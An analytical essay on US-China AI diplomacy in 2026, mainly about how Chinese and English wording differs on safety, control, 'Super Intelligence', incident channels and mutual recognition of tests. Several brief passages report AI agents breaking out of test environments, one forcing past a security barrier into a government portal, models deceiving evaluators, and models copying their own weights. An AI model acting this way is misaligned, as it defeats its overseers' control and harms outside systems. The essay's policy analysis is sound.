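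After Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to 开展 (kaizhan) an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Fudan translates the verb as "launch", but it can also mean "carry out", and Fudan describes the result as a resumption of the Geneva dialogue. The translation matters less than the fact that Washington had issued no parallel statement by June, as Asia Society points out. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit opens with "strategic stability", a phrase the Chinese side also used, and adds that it must rest on "fairness and reciprocity".

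The American and Chinese publics each heard that the other side was negotiating from weakness in the AI talks. The American account came mostly from interviews. Trump said the two leaders had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, described a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", and said China was willing to talk because the United States was ahead. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing its lead.

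In July the Chinese foreign ministry said it wanted to carry out the leaders' "important consensus" (重要共识) on AI. Gongshi (共识) means a shared understanding, which is a weaker commitment than xieyi (协议), a signed, written agreement. American officials tend to say that the leaders "agreed", which can lead English readers to expect a written agreement.

The accounts of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 are closer. Both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, but the accounts differ on the timing of the next round. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), an official English bulletin, puts it "in November", as CCTV does in Chinese. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports the White House version as "by November". A Chinese summary of the American text by Sputnik, the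 Russian state news agency, has 11月前, "before November". The two governments probably meant the same thing, but "by November" can include November, and Sputnik's translation excludes it.

"Incident" is harder to interpret. The official Chinese term, 事件 (shijian), can mean an event of any kind. CCTV describes the channel as one for 突发事件 (tufa shijian), "sudden incidents", a legal term in China that covers natural disasters, accidents, epidemics and threats to public order. Better translation would not resolve the ambiguity, because the negotiators never defined the term. Berkowitz notes that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel. TC260's guidelines on AI incidents do not explicitly address frontier risks, so a Chinese official who relied on them might not think to report a model that had deceived its testers.

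### The military agreement that nobody wrote down

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) describes Xi as urging "safety coordination" in its headline and action on "AI security risks" in its summary. The Chinese word anquan tends to be translated in both ways, as "safety" and as "security". Trump opposed global rules on AI but said the two countries had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". China's account stressed keeping AI "always under human control".

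Bessent went further the next day, telling CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as adding that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

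The Chinese phrase doesn't show whether Bessent was right. "Always under human control" matches the wording in Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, 始终处于人类控制之下, which covers AI in general and does not mention armed forces. Bessent's version would also go well beyond Lima, which concerned only nuclear weapons. Perhaps Xi repeated the usual wording and Bessent applied it to weapons, or the leaders may have said more than Beijing chose to publish. A planner who treated the agreement as settled would be relying on one official's interview.

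The Chinese wording on human control also varies more than the English suggests. At the White House in September, Xi called for keeping 人类对人工智能技术的管控 (human *guankong* of AI technology), which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) rendered with the familiar English phrase in its headline. But *guankong* (管控) combines "manage" and "control", and Chinese diplomats also use it for keeping disagreements between countries within bounds. It suggests supervising a technology, while *kongzhi* (控制), the word in the 2023 formula, fits keeping a machine under control somewhat better. Readouts summarize what leaders say, so the difference may only reflect which word an official preferred that day.

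| Meeting | Chinese account | American account | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Objection to American restrictions | Objection to Chinese misuse of AI | Political |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the use of nuclear weapons | The same | None |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Agreement to hold an AI dialogue | Interviews about guardrails and non-state actors | Political |
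| Washington, September 2026 | "AI" dialogue, next round in November | "Super Intelligence" dialogue, next meeting by November | Political on the name, linguistic on the date |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | AI always under human control | "Joint guardrails"; humans in military decisions | Political, with some vagueness in the Chinese formula |

Most of these differences would remain even with perfect translation, because the two governments chose to publish different things. An analyst can see most of those choices by reading both English versions.

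### "Super Intelligence" in Chinese

The oddest difference is over the name of the technology. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the September visit announced that the two sides would call AI "super intelligence", or SI, and named the new talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". In a post earlier that day, Trump had claimed only that Xi "seemed to like" the name, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). On 29 September Trump ordered the US government to use "Super Intelligence" for all AI.

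Chinese official texts have not adopted the new American term. Xinhua announced a dialogue on "artificial intelligence" and did not mention the new term. The Chinese news outlet Caixin reported the outcome as a channel for 人工智能事件, "artificial intelligence incidents". Three days after the summit, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun referred to the 人工智能对话机制, the "AI dialogue mechanism", according to a report on the news portal Sina. CCTV calls the talks the AI dialogue. It prints the American term as 超级智能 (chaoji zhineng), but in quotation marks and as the name Trump wants his own government to use.

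Only the White House has said that Xi agreed to the name, and his government still uses the old one. Xi may have acknowledged the new name politely over dinner. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) attributed the claim, but Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reported as fact that both leaders had agreed to the name.

The American name is also awkward to translate. Chaoji zhineng is the ordinary Chinese word for superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than people, and it is the title of the Chinese edition of Nick Bostrom's book. English can distinguish the president's "Super Intelligence" from the older idea with a space and capital letters. Chinese has neither, so a literal translation makes a dialogue about all AI sound like one about machines that nobody has built yet. Quotation marks are one of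 the few ways to avoid this, but they only work in writing.

Trump's reason for the change, that "artificial" means fake, doesn't work in Chinese either. The Chinese word, rengong (人工), means made or done by people, and callers to Chinese helplines ask for rengong to reach a human. CCTV translated his argument literally, which must have puzzled viewers.

The confusion so far seems to be mostly in English. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi had discussed superintelligence (SI) in Shenzhen without defining it. Trump may only have meant AI. Faisal explains SI as the administration's term for "advanced AI", although the order covers everything the government used to call AI. A researcher who counts mentions of superintelligence in American documents before and after September 2026 could mistake this change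 of vocabulary for a sudden rise in concern.

Negotiators face a more specific risk of misunderstanding. In the week of the Washington summit, American lawmakers proposed a ban on superintelligence, according to Al Jazeera. In Chinese, what those lawmakers want to ban and what the two presidents want to discuss have the same name. Interpreters can easily explain this if asked.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

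According to one argument, all of these talks are pointless because China is racing to build superintelligence and would use it to dominate the world. On this view, if the United States slowed down for the sake of safety, China would get there first.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) traces how common this view has become in Washington. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental tasks as well as people. Rendall and colleagues think a race would be dangerous whoever was ahead, because it could provoke a war or lead both sides to neglect keeping control of their AI.

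Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the race exists. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge AI governance researcher, who concludes that the story of a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors probably believe it, while others, including technology companies that lobby against regulation, gain from it. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, and that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. They write that China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it were racing, "at any rate in public".

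The proposals cite only English-language sources on what China says and does. Some draw on Chinese material, but the claim is about what Chinese leaders say, so it needs checking in Chinese.

The originals mostly support Ó hÉigeartaigh. In the CCTV report, the word for a race, jingsai (竞赛), comes from Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, who promises to win it. Xi, speaking at the White House, used jingzheng (竞争), ordinary competition, and added that the two countries had even more room to cooperate. A diplomat would say that anywhere, so it is weak evidence alone. The domestic documents are stronger evidence, since the Third Plenum decision and TC260's frameworks set no target date for superintelligence. Trivium China concludes from Xi's July speech that Beijing puts the long-term development of AI ahead of a sprint to build the most advanced model.

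Chinese engineers also mean something more modest by AGI. The laboratory staff Graylin and colleagues met in Shanghai defined it as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treated it as one long-term goal among several. An American who hears that a Chinese company is pursuing AGI may think it is trying to build a godlike machine.

China's behaviour over chips is the best evidence that it is not in a hurry to reach superintelligence. In 2026 the United States approved purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips by about ten Chinese companies, with a limit of 75,000 each, according to Fudan University. By late May none had arrived. Trump said China had chosen not to approve the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips. Fudan blames the American terms, which include a share of the revenue for the US government and testing on American soil that Chinese officials fear could hide tampering. Even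 so, a government that thought a few months could be decisive would probably have accepted those terms to get up to 750,000 chips.

But some of the Chinese record goes against Ó hÉigeartaigh. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, told a conference in Hangzhou that AGI was only a beginning and that the final goal was 超级人工智能, artificial superintelligence that improves itself. Rendall and colleagues cite an American news report that China had begun to talk this way. The Chinese commentators who say that Washington fears losing the race also seem comfortable with a race. Beijing refuses to slow down, and dismissed the American proposals of September 2026 as fearmongering.

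Chinese companies compete hard for customers, but that does not refute Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim, which concerns only a race to superintelligence for the sake of lasting dominance. The argument that restraint is futile also depends on China not restraining itself in return, and Chinese sources are much less reassuring on that point. They show a government that wants both supervision and growth, but not one that would accept a pause. An American pause that relied on China to follow could well fail, but testing, incident reporting and limits on particular uses would not require either side to stop.

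### Whether China has the same fears

Optimists make the opposite mistake. Paul Triolo, one of Graylin's co-authors, heard a leading safety researcher joke in Shanghai that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". Jack Clark made the same point more formally when he said that China cares about the same safety risks.

China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary for Chinese readers on the September agreement, published on a state news site, gives a different impression. It praises the new dialogue, explains why it matters and names four risks: false information, leaks of personal data, algorithmic discrimination and malicious misuse. It says AI must be 受控于人 (shoukong yu ren), "controlled by people", but does not suggest that a system might escape that control. Of these four risks, only misuse would rank high on a typical Western list of extreme risks. An American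 delegation that arrived expecting to discuss deceptive models could find that its hosts had prepared to discuss false information.

The CCTV report shows that Chinese state television is willing to describe loss of control to a mass audience. It reports that OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and that another OpenAI agent forced its way into an Australian government health portal after a security barrier had stopped it. It also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, as saying that no country wants AI to take over. But all of its examples are American, and it attributes the anxiety, which it says has an "AI doomsday" tinge (“AI末日”色彩), to American society.

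A Chinese viewer could reasonably conclude that American companies are careless. Safety researchers, by contrast, fear that any sufficiently capable model might behave this way, including a Chinese one. TC260's third framework comes closer to their view, since it treats such behaviour as a flaw in existing models without naming companies. The claim of shared fears is about right for TC260's technical staff and a few laboratories, but doubtful for the regulators whose agreement any deal would need. Graylin describes those regulators as focused on information control.

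### Mutual recognition of safety tests

Mutual recognition is a concrete scheme that shows more clearly which assumptions the Chinese sources support. Each country would accept the other's tests of an AI model, as regulators already do for some industrial products. The idea is popular. Several people in Shanghai told Graylin and colleagues, unprompted, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Graylin proposes a shared set of tests that both countries recognize.

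The scheme depends first on the Chinese side wanting it, and Chinese-language sources provide fairly good evidence that it does. Zhou Bowen called for it when speaking to Chinese standards experts at TC260's working group on AI safety. The China Economic Net commentary calls for better risk assessment systems and for the two countries to share experience and make joint judgements (经验共享、联合研判). Neither statement binds a ministry, but both addressed a mainly domestic audience.

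It also assumes that a pass means the same thing in both countries, which Chinese sources undermine. Chinese tests concentrate on domestic laws and values, as CAICT has admitted, and the standard behind chatbot registration puts political content first. If Washington recognized a Chinese pass as a whole, it would accept a judgement about political speech. Beijing, by recognizing an American pass, would admit a chatbot that nobody had tested for the content it most wants to control. Siddiqui and colleagues found moderate overlap on evaluations, but they would not have seen this conflict because their categories left out political stability.

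Recognition could still work for individual tests. CAICT's benchmark now covers deception and loss of control, and two laboratories could run a shutdown test like Concordia AI's on the same model and compare results without agreeing on what anquan means. An English-speaking negotiator who knew only that both countries "test for AI safety" would probably propose recognizing safety testing as a whole, which would fail.

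Some assumptions fail on the American side, and this is visible without Chinese sources. Mutual recognition requires each country to show the other how it tests. An executive order of June 2026 set up a process to assess the hacking abilities of the most advanced American models, but the benchmark is classified, according to Asia Society. That same month, officials reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main body for testing such models, to pause publishing its evaluations. CAICT also withholds the names of most models it tests. The two countries' shared worry about criminals is most obvious in cybersecurity, but that is also where they have the most to hide from each other.

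Chemical and biological tests look more promising. Asia Society suggests that weapons of mass destruction may be the easiest place to start, since neither country wants the knowledge to spread to third parties. China's arms control white paper and all three TC260 frameworks give that suggestion some support, though the rules that bind Chinese companies still contain little on the subject.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

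China has its own cooperation scheme, which is mostly not about safety. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is headquartered in Shanghai. Graylin and colleagues name ten members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan but no Gulf state. No major Western democracy signed. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries.

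Graylin describes two readings of WAICO. In the first, it is a rival to the United Nations, meant to set standards before the UN can agree on any. In the second, it offers poorer countries training, data and computing power, much as a proposed UN fund would. He thinks the first reading is right about Beijing's intent and the second is right about what the organization will do, and he recommends that Western governments engage with it. Trivium China is more skeptical because earlier Chinese-led technology bodies have often faded.

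This disagreement has little to do with translation, because the Chinese name, 世界人工智能合作组织, includes the word "cooperation" just as the English does, and neither mentions safety or governance. Anyone who proposes that WAICO host safety testing would be adding a purpose that most of its members did not join for. At the UN's first dialogue on AI governance, in Geneva ten days earlier, most non-governmental groups ranked safety first, but governments ranked capacity building above it.

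### Glossaries, joint statements and maps of agencies

Several groups have tried to reduce the language problem. The Brookings Institution in Washington and a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track II dialogue on AI since 2019, in which scholars and former officials meet to inform their governments. Its products include a joint glossary of AI terms.

The idea of a shared glossary comes from arms control. In 2008 American and Chinese scientists published a nuclear security glossary of about a thousand terms, and in 2015 the five recognized nuclear powers issued a shorter one after work led by China. These glossaries spared negotiators a good deal of confusion, but the two sides could still mean different things by the same term. The 2008 glossary pairs "deterrence" with its standard Chinese translation, weishe (威慑), which Chinese strategists often use for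 pressure that compels an opponent to act as well as for threats that hold him back.

An AI glossary has the same limit with *anquan*. It can list both meanings, safety and security, but it can't show which one a given sentence intends, and the officials who draft Chinese standards don't have to follow it. Glossaries also date quickly. Any that the two countries finished before September 2026 now lacks the American government's official name for the subject it covers.

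The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which the Safe AI Forum organizes, take a better approach to this problem. They bring together senior scientists from China and the West and publish statements in English and Chinese. Their March 2024 Beijing statement set out red lines that no AI system should cross. One forbids a system to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, and others concern weapons, cyberattacks, deception and the pursuit of power. Because each line describes something a machine does, a Chinese reader and an American reader could agree on whether a model had copied itself even if they disagreed about whether the subject was safety or security.

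These statements carry little authority because the scientists sign for themselves. The Chinese signatories also tend to be people who already speak about extreme risks at home. Publishing in both languages adds little for these scientists, most of whom read each other's papers in English. TC260's third framework lists similar behaviour, including deceiving evaluators, but it cites industry reports, so it is unclear whether the dialogues influenced it.

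Mapping counterpart agencies is perhaps the most useful remedy. Asia Society sets out who does what in the United States and China and finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both, meaning that the people who can test advanced models have little power and those with power lack the expertise to do so. CAISI has agreements with the main American laboratories but can't block a release. China has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks, and at least eight ministries and agencies have some claim to the subject.

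Such a map corrects mistakes that a good translation would leave in place. The State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry each have an arms control section, so someone matching offices by name would pair them, but neither led in Geneva. The National Security Council and the State Department's technology envoy led the American delegation, and the department that handles relations with North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. In 2026 the lead on the American side passed to the Treasury, which has little experience of AI. Maps also go out of date when officials change. In April 2026, for example, the White House removed one head of CAISI after four days in the job.

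### Mistrust and weak bureaucracies

Asia Society barely mentions language in explaining the lack of progress. It argues that mistrust is fundamental, but that the more immediate obstacle is both governments' lack of institutions that can turn a leaders' promise into a working process. Its main example is the Geneva channel, which generalist diplomats ran and which did not survive the change of administration in Washington.

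Events since then mostly support this view. Fudan University confirms that the second round never reached the agenda after Trump took office. The United States tightened its controls on chips for Chinese companies just before the Shenzhen meeting. Chinese contacts told Graylin that they were willing to cooperate but doubted that Americans would keep an agreement. Some also asked why Washington would starve Chinese laboratories of computing power if it wanted them to do more safety testing. A perfect translation would convey these grievances more clearly but would not remove them. Lima also supports this view, because the one sentence that matches in both language versions has not led to another.

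The objection is right about what stops an agreement but less persuasive about what people decide to propose. An American official who believes that China is racing to superintelligence will not ask for talks, and one who believes that Beijing already has the same fears will ask for the wrong talks. Both beliefs are easier to hold without reading Chinese documents. Misreadings can also add to the mistrust that the objection treats as a separate cause. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may start to race if it becomes convinced that the United States already is.

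In Shanghai, Graylin and colleagues heard the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 cited as a precedent. In it, the American and Soviet navies agreed how their ships should behave near each other, although the two governments deeply distrusted each other. The English and Russian texts had equal force, and captains used signals from an international code, in which a particular flag or light stands for a particular manoeuvre. A captain could tell that a ship was about to launch aircraft without knowing what the other navy meant by "security". The new channel for AI incidents has no comparable code yet. A list of specific events, such as an agent breaking out of its test environment or a model copying its own weights to an outside server, would leave translators much less to get wrong.
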